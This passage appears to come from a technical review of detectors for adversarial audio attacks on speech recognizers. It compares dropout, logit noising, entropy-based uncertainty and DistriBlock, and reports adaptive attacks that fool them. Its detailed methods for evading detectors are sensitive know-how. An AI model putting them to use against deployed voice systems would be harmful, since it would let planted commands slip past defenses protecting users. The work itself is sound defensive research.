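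The dropout-robust attack is also not a full joint attack, because its loss does not include the detector's output. The detector only checks whether the 50 transcripts agree with each other, not whether they match the transcript that the recognizer outputs in normal use, with dropout off. In principle, an attacker could look for a perturbation so delicate that it produces the command only when dropout is off. If the 50 runs all returned the original sentence, the histogram would look normal. Jayashankar and colleagues did not try this, and it may be hard to do, but the detector could rule it out by also measuring the distance between the medoid and the normal transcript.

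The results of Feinman and colleagues suggest also testing the speech detector against an attack that continues after it succeeds, such as PGD. The plain attack on speech leaves little margin, so its transcripts are probably unstable under dropout. Those from PGD might be much more stable. On photographs, this kind of attack usually lowered the uncertainty, and the speech detector lacks the second measure that helped with photographs.

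### What a failed search shows

A search for an adversarial perturbation can fail because none exists within the loudness limit or because the search method is poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes these cases by raising the limit. With a large enough perturbation, every attack should succeed, so one that still fails needs improvement.

The reasoning applies well to speech. An attacker who can make the perturbation as loud as they like can replace the recording with a clear voice speaking the command. DeepSpeech transcribes most normal speech consistently at a dropout rate of 0.1, as the detector requires, so it should do the same for this voice. A perturbation that evades the detector should therefore exist, but how quiet it can be is an open question. ZQ-Attack might do well against a dropout detector because it starts from a faint synthetic voice, though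 Fang and colleagues did not test it on one.

Dropout makes the search harder because each gradient depends on which neurons are off, so a step that helps with one set of neurons off may not help with the next. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation, is to average the gradients from several randomly chosen sets of dropped neurons before each step. Jayashankar and colleagues don't mention doing this.

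Averaging gradients over random draws made a large difference in attacks on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines a defense that resembles dropout but is more likely to keep neurons with strong activations. Its designers had tested it only against single-step attacks. An attack that took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced the defended network's accuracy on small photographs to 0%.

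Another defense randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers wrote that an attack over many random choices was computationally impossible and "may not even converge". Such an attack later succeeded on every picture, with success counted only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Feinman's dropout detector also withstood a first joint attack fairly well, but a later one that combined the loss over several dropout draws fooled it 98% of the time.

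There is less evidence from speech, and none of it comes from a dropout detector. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) defended the recognizer DeepSpeech2 by adding random noise to the recording, transcribing 16 noisy copies and voting on each word. They then attacked it with gradients averaged over 16 noise draws per step and no fixed limit on the perturbation's loudness. The transcripts matched the attacker's text with a word error rate of only 4% to 8%, but the perturbation needed roughly 20 to 160 times as much power as it did against the undefended recognizer. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27 dB to between 5 and 14 dB, and people could clearly hear the loudest perturbations.

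Averaging helped the attacker less in this study than it had with images. In an untargeted attack at 35 dB, it raised the defended recognizer's word error rate from 29% to 34%. The increase in loudness therefore seems to come mostly from the defense, and an attacker cannot remove it just by computing better gradients.

The attack that Olivier and colleagues designed to transfer gives more direct evidence about dropout because they left dropout on during the search, typically at a rate of 0.1. With 1,000 steps, the attack produced at least 96% of the attacker's characters on six of the seven wav2vec 2.0 models it was built on. Two of these six had no self-supervised pretraining. So a targeted search through dropout at 0.1 is feasible on some recognizers. But these models were trained with the same dropout settings, whereas DeepSpeech was trained with half that rate. The researchers also did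 not report how stable the transcripts were with dropout on, so the examples might still be easy to detect.

*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) explains why averaging cannot fully cancel the effect of randomness. An attacker computes the perturbation with one set of random draws, but the network uses a new set to classify the result, and the best attack direction differs slightly between sets. Averaging over more draws brings the attacker closer to the direction that works best on average, but the best direction for the new draws will still differ from it. In experiments on image classifiers, including two with dropout, attacks became stronger with more draws but never found the ideal direction exactly.

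They also found that classifying each picture with more random draws does not make a network more robust. Accuracy under attack was about 43% for the network with a dropout rate of 0.3 and about 47% for the one with a rate of 0.6, whether each picture was classified with 1 draw or 100. By analogy, a dropout detector's 50 runs make its measurement of disagreement more reliable but probably do not make the recognizer harder to fool in each run.

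The attack's failure at a dropout rate of 0.1 was therefore probably due in part to a weak search, although dropout may also force attackers to use louder perturbations. An experiment would settle this if it averaged the gradient over ten or more dropout draws at that rate, gradually relaxed the loudness limit, and reported how loud the perturbation must be before the detector misses it. If people can easily hear that perturbation, the detector is useful even though an attack can evade it.

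### Adding noise just before decoding

Transcribing every recording 50 times takes a lot of computation. In *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, Park, Ji and Kim (2021) run the network only once and add random noise to its logits instead. Logits are the raw scores for each character in each frame, which the recognizer converts to probabilities. In attacked recordings, the highest score typically exceeded the second-highest by about 4 to 6. In normal recordings, the gap varied more and was often larger, up to about 10.

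Their detector makes four noisy transcripts, each by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every score and decoding the result. It then calculates the character error rate of each, which is its edit distance from the normal transcript divided by the length of the normal transcript. If the average is above 60%, it flags the recording. Unlike the medoid method, it accounts for length and uses the recognizer's normal transcript as the reference, so it would catch a command that appears only when no noise is added.

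Park and colleagues tested the detector on DeepSpeech with LibriSpeech recordings. It made no errors on 500 normal clips and 500 plain Carlini–Wagner attacks, or on the same number of clips with a black-box attack. They also played recordings through a loudspeaker in a small room and recorded them with a phone. In this test, the detector flagged 0.6% of normal recordings by mistake and missed 1.4% of 500 attacks designed for over-the-air use. An earlier detector that adds artificial echoes to the recording missed 10.6% of the same attacks.

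These results look better than those for dropout, but the two studies used different speech collections and target phrases. Park and colleagues did not test attacks designed to withstand their noise. They predicted that such attacks would be difficult because of the computing required, but this is doubtful because the noise is added only after the network has computed its scores. An attacker can compute exact gradients through the network without averaging over random draws, and only needs to widen the gap between the chosen character's score and the others. Carlini and Wagner's image attack already has a setting for this kind of gap.

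If the scores of two characters each receive independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2. The noise then reverses the order of the two characters about 12% of the time when the gap between their scores is 5, and less than 1% of the time when it is 10. The attacker would therefore have to roughly double the typical gap, which would probably make the perturbation louder.

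## Bayesian networks, ensembles and entropy in a digit recognizer

A recognizer's output probabilities also carry information about its uncertainty, and a single run can be enough to compute them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) compared four measures of uncertainty on four versions of a small recognizer for spoken digits. One version used a standard neural network, and the other three used methods designed for estimating uncertainty. Entropy, the simplest measure, detected attacks about equally well on all four versions.

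The recognizer is a hybrid system, an older design that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model represents each word as a chain of short states, 95 in total, and specifies which states can follow which. For each frame, the network converts MFCCs and their rates of change into a probability for each state. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable path through the states, which gives the digits. The networks had only two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Däubener and colleagues trained them on about 8,000 recordings from TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digit sequences.

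### Four acoustic models

A standard network has one fixed set of weights and gives one probability distribution per frame. These probabilities can be misleading on unfamiliar input. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch a classifier that assigns a probability of 1 to a class at a point far from all its training data, where the data say little about the right answer. The other three models address this by averaging the predictions of T networks:

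p̄(c) = (p₁(c) + … + p_T(c)) / T

Here pₜ(c) is the probability that network t gives to state c. The models differ in where the T networks come from.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. It starts from a prior distribution, which the training data narrow to a posterior. The exact posterior is usually too hard to compute, so training fits a simpler distribution q by maximizing

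E[log p(y | x, θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is large if weights θ drawn from q predict the correct states y well. The second penalizes q for differing from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Däubener and colleagues followed *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors* (Louizos and Welling, 2016), which puts a Gaussian distribution over whole weight matrices to capture how the weights in a layer vary together. They made each prediction by averaging the outputs of five networks drawn from q.

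Monte Carlo dropout creates each of its networks by running the model once with dropout on, following Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation of dropout. Däubener and colleagues averaged the probabilities of 100 such networks, and recognition was less accurate with only five. Jayashankar and colleagues instead measured distances between finished transcripts.

A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks by default, all trained on the full data. They found that varying the starting weights and the order of training examples made the networks diverse enough, and that giving each network its own random sample of the data made the results worse. Däubener and colleagues also used five networks.

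On 1,000 normal recordings, word accuracy was 99.4% for the ensemble, 99.1% for the standard network, 98.1% for the Bayesian network and 97.3% for dropout. The dropout model made three times as many errors as the standard network.

### Four measures of uncertainty

Entropy measures how widely the averaged prediction spreads over the states:

H = −Σ p̄(c) · log p̄(c)

Entropy is 0 if one state has all the probability and is highest, at ln 95 or about 4.55, if all 95 states are equally likely. Däubener and colleagues computed it for every frame and used the highest value as the recording's score, so a single uncertain frame can expose an attack.

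Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of their averaged prediction:

MI = H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_T)) / T

The remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses the same quantity to decide which training example a person should label next. It selects the example on which plausible versions of a model disagree most.

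The other two measures also respond to disagreement. The variance of a state's probability is the average of pₜ(c)² minus p̄(c)². The averaged KL divergence compares each network's prediction with the next one's:

aKLD = (1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ Σ_c pₜ(c) · log(pₜ(c) / pₜ₊₁(c))

Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are only two possible states. The table gives each member's probabilities for the two states and the resulting measures:

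| First member | Second member | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | infinite |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 1.76 |
| 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the averaged prediction is 50/50, so its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the first row, each member's entropy is also ln 2, and subtracting it leaves a mutual information of 0. In the second row, each member's entropy is 0, so the mutual information is ln 2. The entropy of the averaged prediction is therefore the same whether both members predict 50/50 or each gives full probability to a different answer.

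Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, see a weakness in entropy, which is high for a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 even when nobody has tampered with it. Networks trained on such digits should all give roughly 50/50, so the mutual information stays low. An input unlike anything in the training data should make the networks disagree, which raises the mutual information. By this argument, mutual information should be the better detector. They also show that variance is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, so the two should usually behave alike.

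### A detector fitted to normal speech

Däubener and colleagues turned each measure into a one-class detector, which learns only what normal recordings look like. They computed the scores of 1,000 normal recordings that they had set aside and fitted a Gaussian distribution to them, which requires only the mean μ and standard deviation σ. The detector flags a new recording if its score s is improbable under this distribution. This is the same as flagging it if

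|s − μ| > k · σ

where the operator chooses k. If normal scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, a recording with a score of 2.0 is 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, and a detector with k = 3 flags it. It also flags a score of 0.05, because a recording can be suspicious for having too little uncertainty.

If the scores were Gaussian, k = 2.58 would give a false positive rate of 1%. Real scores may be skewed, especially since each is the maximum over many frames, so it would be safer to check the rate on other normal recordings.

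The detector needs no attack data because μ, σ and k all come from normal speech. It therefore cannot overfit to one attack method, a weakness Däubener and colleagues saw in earlier trained detectors. However, the choice of measure made a very large difference in this study, and normal recordings alone don't show which measure separates them from attacks.

### Results on attacked digit sequences

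The attacker's text was a random sequence of one to five digits. Forced alignment, a tool normally used in training, determined which state each frame should have for the recognizer to output those digits. PGD then pushed the network toward these states. Däubener and colleagues tested the detectors on 1,000 normal and 1,000 attacked recordings, first with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and then with a fainter limit of 0.02. The AUROCs were as follows:

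| Network | Limit | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Averaged KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 0.989 | – | – | – |
| Standard | 0.02 | 0.997 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | 0.05 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.455 | 0.892 |
| Ensemble | 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.461 | 0.624 |
| Dropout | 0.05 | 0.978 | 0.498 | 0.637 | 0.443 |
| Dropout | 0.02 | 0.991 | 0.411 | 0.937 | 0.578 |
| Bayesian | 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.794 | 0.667 | 0.777 |
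| Bayesian | 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.462 | 0.489 | 0.448 |

Entropy was the best measure in every row except one, where the ensemble's mutual information was slightly better. The other measures were erratic. Mutual information was excellent on the ensemble but no better than guessing on dropout. The ensemble's variance was slightly worse than guessing, which is odd if variance approximates mutual information. The way the study combined frames into one score may be part of the reason, but the paper specifies that method only for entropy.

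The standard network makes only one prediction per frame, so entropy is the only one of the four measures it can use. Its AUROC was within 0.001 of the ensemble's and the Bayesian network's at both limits, and higher than the dropout model's. The gain in detection therefore came from entropy, and averaging over several networks added almost nothing. An operator could get this gain from a single run of an existing recognizer, without the hundred runs of the dropout model or the five networks of the ensemble.

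Detectors with these high AUROCs can still make many errors. If normal and attacked scores both followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.989 would mean a detection rate of about 82% at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.998 would mean about 96%. These conversions are rough, but they show that small differences in AUROC near 1 can correspond to large differences in detection rate.

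### Why entropy worked so well

The entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of the mutual information and the average entropy of the individual networks. Where detection was near chance with mutual information but near perfect with entropy, the useful signal must have come mostly from the average entropy of the individual networks. These networks were apparently undecided in some frames of the attacked recordings, as in the first row of the two-member example, and mutual information subtracts this uncertainty.

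One plausible reason is that an attack on speech has to succeed in many frames at once, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to change only one distribution. The speech attack may produce the chosen digits but leave the network uncertain in a few frames, and the maximum captures the most uncertain of them.

Entropy also detected the fainter attacks slightly better on all four models. The network output the attacker's digits more reliably as the limit rose to about 0.04, so a larger limit probably also lets the attack raise the network's confidence in the wrong states. The differences are small, but they suggest that the most successful attacks may be the hardest to detect by entropy. Däubener and colleagues appear to have scored all attacked recordings together, including those on which the attack only partly worked. Smith and Gal also report results for successful attacks alone,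 which would have been useful here too.

The normal recordings also favored entropy. Clearly spoken digits rarely produce uncertain predictions in a trained recognizer, so few of them have high entropy. Noise, mumbling or a word other than a digit could raise the entropy without any attack. Mutual information should avoid this weakness, but the study did not test such recordings.

### Resistance to the attacker's text

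Apart from detection, the methods for estimating uncertainty also made it harder to plant a command. With a limit of 0.05 or more, the ensemble, dropout and Bayesian models transcribed the attacker's digits with a word accuracy of 0.4 to 0.7, while the standard network's accuracy on those digits was almost 50% higher. However, all four models lost the speaker's original digits to a similar extent.

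Randomness explains part of this resistance, because the dropout and Bayesian models use new random draws for each recording. Däubener and Fischer later showed that larger variation in a network's gradients tends to widen the angle between the attacker's direction and the best attack direction.

Averaging over several draws, the usual remedy, weakened the attack in preliminary tests on the digit recognizer. Däubener and colleagues suggest that the Viterbi algorithm is responsible, because it favors paths that are consistent over time and returned the original digits more often for the averaged examples. They therefore used one draw at a time, which gave the attacker the best results they had found. The finding may also depend on whether they averaged the networks' predictions or their losses, which they do not specify. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends attacking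 the loss of the averaged prediction, because averaging the losses of the individual networks usually gives a weaker attack.

The ensemble's resistance needs a different explanation because its five networks are fixed. If the attack also used one network at a time against the ensemble, the resistance may be another case of attacks transferring poorly between separately trained copies. An attacker with all the weights could compute the gradient of the exact average of the five, which might shrink the ensemble's advantage.

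### The opposite result on images

Smith and Gal ran a similar comparison on photographs of cats and dogs, using a dropout network. Under attacks that took many steps, entropy had an AUROC of 0.05 to 0.07, while mutual information reached 0.66 to 0.73. An AUROC so far below 0.5 means that attacked pictures nearly always had lower entropy than normal ones, as one would expect from an attack that keeps raising the probability of a wrong class. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), conventionally trained image classifiers also tended to give confident wrong answers under attack.

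The apparent advantage of mutual information disappeared when Feng and colleagues checked the code and corrected several errors, including badly cropped comparison pictures and a double application of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. After the corrections, neither measure detected attacks better than chance.

They then ran their own tests with several kinds of Bayesian networks. They mixed equal numbers of normal and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across many rejection rates. Random rejection would score 50%. On CIFAR10, three Bayesian methods, including dropout, scored between 20% and 23% under PGD, because the detector mostly rejected normal images. The attack was designed only to cause wrong answers and did not take uncertainty into account.

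High entropy under attack is therefore a finding about a particular recognizer and attack rather than a general property of neural networks, and a designer has to check it again on any new system. A two-sided detector such as the Gaussian one offers some protection if an attack lowers entropy instead, since it also flags scores that are too low. But it can do little if normal inputs already have an entropy close to zero.

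### Limits of the digit study

The digit recognizer has only ten words and 95 states, so few sounds are easy to confuse. A general recognizer has to distinguish thousands of words, many of which sound alike, so its entropy on normal speech could be higher and more variable. Däubener and colleagues said the next step was to test a larger vocabulary, and Pizarro and colleagues later found that entropy also helps detect adversarial audio on general recognizers.

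The hybrid decoder also limits how far the conclusions apply to other recognizers. The attack on it targets a specific state for every frame, whereas a CTC recognizer can produce the same text from many frame-by-frame strings. An attacker on a CTC recognizer therefore has more freedom to choose a string on which the network is certain. The Viterbi algorithm's effect on averaged attacks may also be absent in recognizers that decode differently.

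The most serious gap is that the study's attacker, who knew every weight of the recognizer, did not try to affect the entropy score. An attacker who can compute gradients for the target text can also compute them for the entropy, so this would require no new method. Switching to mutual information would not help against an attack that lowers entropy, because mutual information can never exceed entropy.

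Attacks on image classifiers already use this approach. Feng and colleagues used 40 steps to make the classifier wrong and another 40 to lower its uncertainty. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, found that a classifier's confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when its answer is wrong. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed attacks that steer a Bayesian model's whole predictive distribution toward one the attacker chooses. On speech, using the maximum entropy over frames makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to keep entropy low in every frame.

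An attacker may also want to raise the uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) examines attacks that manipulate uncertainty, whether or not the prediction is correct, to make a model's output useless to the person or program relying on it. If a voice assistant refuses recordings flagged as uncertain, such an attack could block the owner's commands without changing the transcript.

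## How DistriBlock reads output probabilities, and the attack designed against it

Entropy worked well on a recognizer with a ten-word vocabulary, but a practical detector has to work on recognizers with thousands of tokens, in several languages and with background noise. Pizarro and colleagues built DistriBlock for such systems. It needs only one run of the recognizer and works with any model that computes a probability distribution over tokens at each step. They also designed an attack that largely defeated DistriBlock, and proposed a second check to catch that attack.

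### From token probabilities to a score

DistriBlock reduces the distribution at each step to six numbers, which Pizarro and colleagues call characteristics. Four are the distribution's entropy and its largest, smallest and median token probabilities. The other two measure how much the distribution changes by the next step. Frames overlap and most sounds last for several of them, so in normal speech, neighboring distributions should be similar. The noise in an attacked recording might make them differ more.

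The first measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The digit study used it to compare networks, but here it compares the distribution at step t, written pₜ, with the one at the next step. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives the same result in either direction. It compares both distributions with their average m:

JS = ½ · KL(pₜ ‖ m) + ½ · KL(pₜ₊₁ ‖ m)

Suppose a recognizer has only four tokens. In a normal recording, their probabilities are 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 at one step and 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 at the next. In an attacked recording, they are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, followed by 0.30, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05. The characteristics at the first step are:

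| Characteristic | Normal recording | Attacked recording |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Largest probability | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Smallest probability | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Median probability | 0.015 | 0.125 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.001 | 0.09 |

DistriBlock then combines each characteristic's values across all steps by taking their mean, median, minimum or maximum. For example, if the entropy at four steps is 0.21, 0.15, 1.10 and 0.14, the mean is 0.40 and the maximum is 1.10. Applying these four methods to the six characteristics gives 24 scores per recording.

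The simplest version applies the Gaussian method of Däubener and colleagues to one of these scores. The second is an ensemble that takes a majority vote among three, five, seven or nine such detectors. The third is a neural network with three layers of 72 neurons, which uses all the scores and trains on 80 normal and 80 attacked clips.

On a separate set of clips, the mean entropy and the mean of the median probability did best, each with an average AUROC of 0.987. The maximum entropy, which the digit study used, reached 0.981. Measures of change between steps were less reliable. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence had an average AUROC of 0.67, and in the main tests its AUROC ranged from 0.49 on an Italian recognizer to 0.98 on an English one.

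Pizarro and colleagues were surprised that the median worked so well and do not explain why. In a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, the median probability cannot exceed 0.0004, so it measures how much probability the recognizer gives to tokens it has almost ruled out. Park and colleagues observed smaller gaps between raw scores in attacked recordings than in normal ones, which may help explain the median's success. The difference was clearer for the third-highest score than for the second. If this trend continues down the ranking, a token in the middle would be very informative.

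### Tests in four languages

Pizarro and colleagues tested seven recognizers with three architectures. Two combine wav2vec 2.0 with CTC, one for German and one for Mandarin. Three are encoder-decoder systems with recurrent networks, one for Italian and two for English. The last two are Transformers, one for Mandarin and one for English. The recognizers' vocabularies range from 32 to 21,128 tokens.

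For each recognizer, the researchers took 100 normal clips of up to five seconds and made an attacked version of each, using the Carlini–Wagner attack and then a psychoacoustic one. Each clip had its own target text with as many tokens as the original transcript. Nearly all the attacks succeeded. The researchers also made noisy versions of the normal clips by adding background sounds and room echo, which raised the English Transformer's word error rate from 3.1% to 11.9%.

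They compared DistriBlock with two earlier detectors. Noise flooding adds random noise until the transcript changes, which takes less noise if the recording is adversarial. The other detector comes from *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018). It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the seven recognizers:

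| Detector | Carlini–Wagner, clean speech | Carlini–Wagner, noisy speech | Psychoacoustic, clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise flooding | 0.896 | 0.948 | 0.902 |
| Temporal dependency | 0.953 | 0.933 | 0.959 |
| DistriBlock, Gaussian | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| DistriBlock, neural network | 0.989 | 0.952 | 0.988 |

The Gaussian detector uses the mean of the median probability. It did about as well as the neural network on clean speech and better on noisy speech, even though it was trained without any attacked recordings. The results on noisy speech also ease a concern about the digit study, which tested only clear speech. Noise makes normal recordings look more suspicious, but far less suspicious than most attacked ones.

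The number of words in the transcript made little difference to detection. With one exception, the AUROC stayed above 0.98 for transcripts from two words to ten or more, though some of these groups must have been very small. DistriBlock is also fast. Its neural-network version added about 20 milliseconds per clip on a data-center graphics card, compared with about 400 for transcription.

### The false alarm rate

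To measure accuracy, Pizarro and colleagues chose thresholds on separate clips, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 1%. On targeted attacks, the Gaussian detector averaged 91.6% accuracy and the neural network 92.6%, compared with 85.0% for noise flooding and 86.7% for temporal dependency.

However, the detailed counts suggest that the 1% is the share of attacks the detector missed rather than the share of normal recordings it flagged. On the Italian recognizer, the Gaussian detector has 96 "true positives" out of 100 for each of three untargeted attacks, while its "false positives" vary from 23 to 84. The three tests used the same threshold and the same 100 normal clips, so the constant count must come from the normal clips. A "positive" therefore appears to be a recording that the detector accepts as normal. The other six recognizers show the same pattern.

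On this reading, the Gaussian detector wrongly flagged about 12% of clean normal clips on average. The rate was zero on two of the English recognizers but 33% on the third, which uses a language model. In the earlier example of a million recordings, 12% would mean about 120,000 false alarms. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold.

DistriBlock was weaker on the untargeted attacks. One was PGD. Another, called Kenansville, removes faint frequency components from the speech, and the third, a genetic attack, improves a perturbation by trial and error. The last column follows from reading the counts in this way:

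| Attack | AUROC, Gaussian | AUROC, neural network | Attacks missed, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.87 | 0.80 | 43% |
| Kenansville | 0.90 | 0.92 | 28% |
| Genetic | 0.60 | 0.69 | 77% |

The genetic attack changed the fewest words, with word error rates of 18% to 44%, which may be why it was hard to detect. A recognizer that gets one word wrong may be uncertain for only a few steps, and averaging over the whole recording hides that uncertainty.

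### An attack that includes the detector's score

Unlike the digit study, the DistriBlock paper tests an attacker who also tries to get a normal score from the detector. Pizarro and colleagues added a penalty for this to the usual attack. With s as the detector's score and s̄ as its average on normal recordings, the attacker minimizes

0.7 · [ℓ(x + δ, t) + c · ‖δ‖²] + 0.3 · |s(x + δ) − s̄|

The part in brackets is the usual attack loss. The last term is a penalty that pulls the score toward that of a typical normal recording. Against an ensemble, the penalty adds up the differences between each score and its typical value for normal recordings. Against the neural network, it is the distance between the network's output and 1, which stands for "normal".

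The search started from 100 attacked clips that already fooled the recognizer, so the attacker only had to keep the target transcript while changing the detector's score. The search ran for 1,000 steps. The limit on the perturbation's size stayed fixed for the first 500 steps and then gradually tightened.

Nearly all the new examples still produced the target text, and average detection accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, depending on the version of DistriBlock. The Gaussian detector did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the penalty moved attacked clips to the center of the normal range, where they looked more typical than many normal clips. The ensemble of nine did best, but its 90% accuracy on the German recognizer raised its average considerably.

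The perturbations also became much louder. Pizarro and colleagues measured this with the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average of the decibel ratios of speech to perturbation in short segments of the audio. Across the seven recognizers, it fell from a range of 15 to 32 dB to a range of −12 to 4 dB. At 0 dB, the perturbation is about as powerful as the speech in a typical segment, so anyone listening would notice it.

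An attacker may be able to avoid detection with less noise. The score only has to fall on the normal side of the threshold, but this penalty keeps pushing it toward the average. A penalty that stopped once the score crossed the threshold would give the attacker more room to make the perturbation quieter.

### Quieter versions of the attack

Pizarro and colleagues tried several other settings, reported in an appendix. When they tightened the limit from the start, the perturbations stayed quiet but DistriBlock still detected most of them. When they increased the weight of the penalty after each success, the AUROC fell to 0.47 on the Italian recognizer and 0.53 on an English one, but stayed above 0.9 on two others. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio was between 7 and 16 dB.

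A third variant penalized two scores at once, the mean of the median probability and the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table compares its noise level with those of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack and the main adaptive attack. Higher values mean less noise:

| Recognizer | Ordinary attack | Main adaptive attack | Two-score attack | AUROC on two-score attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Italian | 17.8 dB | −1.5 dB | 16.0 dB | 0.80 |
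| Recurrent, English | 14.9 dB | 0.2 dB | 14.1 dB | 0.85 |
| Recurrent, English, with language model | 17.5 dB | 3.8 dB | 17.3 dB | 0.87 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 22.2 dB | −4.3 dB | 21.9 dB | 0.52 |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 20.6 dB | −12.1 dB | 17.6 dB | 0.44 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 31.9 dB | 1.2 dB | 27.6 dB | 0.53 |
| Transformer, English | 27.9 dB | 2.0 dB | 22.8 dB | 0.76 |

On three of the seven recognizers, detection was no better than chance, even though the perturbation was at most 4.3 dB louder than in the ordinary attack. This contradicts the paper's main conclusion about adaptive attacks, that either DistriBlock still detects them or they are noisy enough for a filter to expose. According to the appendix, the two-score attack is quieter, but the detectors still caught many of its examples. That is true on average, but an attacker targeting one of these three recognizers would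 have no reason to use the louder version.

### Comparing transcripts before and after filtering

The second check transcribes the recording before and after filtering, and flags it if the transcripts differ too much. A low-pass filter first removes everything above 7 kHz. Spectral gating, a denoising method, then estimates a noise level for each frequency band and suppresses sound below it. The check resembles a comparison detector, but it uses one recognizer on two versions of the recording instead of two recognizers.

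Pizarro and colleagues made a set of adaptive examples against each version of DistriBlock and ran the filter check on them. The table shows average accuracy, with the difference between transcripts measured by words and by characters:

| Version attacked | DistriBlock alone | Filter check, words | Filter check, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 45.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 49.9% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
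| Ensemble of seven | 50.9% | 87.9% | 90.4% |
| Ensemble of nine | 60.5% | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Neural network | 54.1% | 96.6% | 97.2% |

With noisy normal clips, accuracy was slightly lower, at 86% to 95%. It was lowest on the Mandarin Transformer, at 69% to 87%.

The filter check needs a second transcription, so using it on every recording would roughly double the computation and add far more than DistriBlock's 20 milliseconds. False alarms would also increase if the system flagged a recording whenever either check did. The researchers tested the filter check separately and give no false positive rate for the two checks combined.

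They also did not report how well the filter check works on the quieter two-score examples. It might work very well, since denoising alone often removed the plain perturbations that Jayashankar and colleagues tested. If the check works because perturbations are fragile, its success doesn't depend on the adaptive attack being loud, but an attacker could try to make the perturbation less fragile.

### If the attacker also optimizes through the filter

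The adaptive attack accounts for DistriBlock but not the filter. An attacker who knew about both would add a third goal: making the filtered recording also produce the target text. The transcripts of the filtered and unfiltered recordings would then match, however loud the perturbation was. Neither the original paper nor its 2026 follow-up tests this, and no one else appears to have published such a test on DistriBlock.

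The low-pass filter would be a minor obstacle, because an attacker can keep the perturbation below its 7 kHz cutoff. A recording with 16,000 samples per second contains frequencies only up to 8 kHz, so the filter removes just the top eighth of the range. Spectral gating is harder to plan for because what it removes depends on the recording. However, Pizarro and colleagues used a version written in PyTorch, a standard library for computing gradients, which should make it easier to include in the attack.

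The closest evidence comes from *WaveGuard* (2021), which describes a detector that compares DeepSpeech's transcripts of a recording before and after changing the audio. The study includes an attack that weights the losses for the original and changed recordings equally. When the gradient of a change was hard to compute, the attacker approximated it, in the simplest case by treating the change as if it left the audio unaltered.

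This attack reduced the filtering-based detector's AUROC to 0.45 and its accuracy to 50%. The perturbation was only slightly louder, with a peak 44.1 dB below that of the speech, compared with 45.3 dB for an attack on the undefended recognizer. Only 72% of the filtered recordings produced exactly the target text, but the other transcripts were close enough to it that the comparison could not separate attacked from normal recordings.

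Other changes to the audio were harder to defeat. One reduces the sound to a mel spectrogram, a coarse record of its energy at the frequencies that matter to human hearing, and then reconstructs a waveform. With this change, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.97 when the perturbation's peak was 29.4 dB below that of the speech, and the attack defeated it only when the peak was raised to 15.1 dB below. Linear predictive coding, which rebuilds speech from a compact model of each short segment, failed at 16.7 dB below. Replacing DistriBlock's filters with one of these methods might therefore force an informed attacker to use a much louder perturbation.

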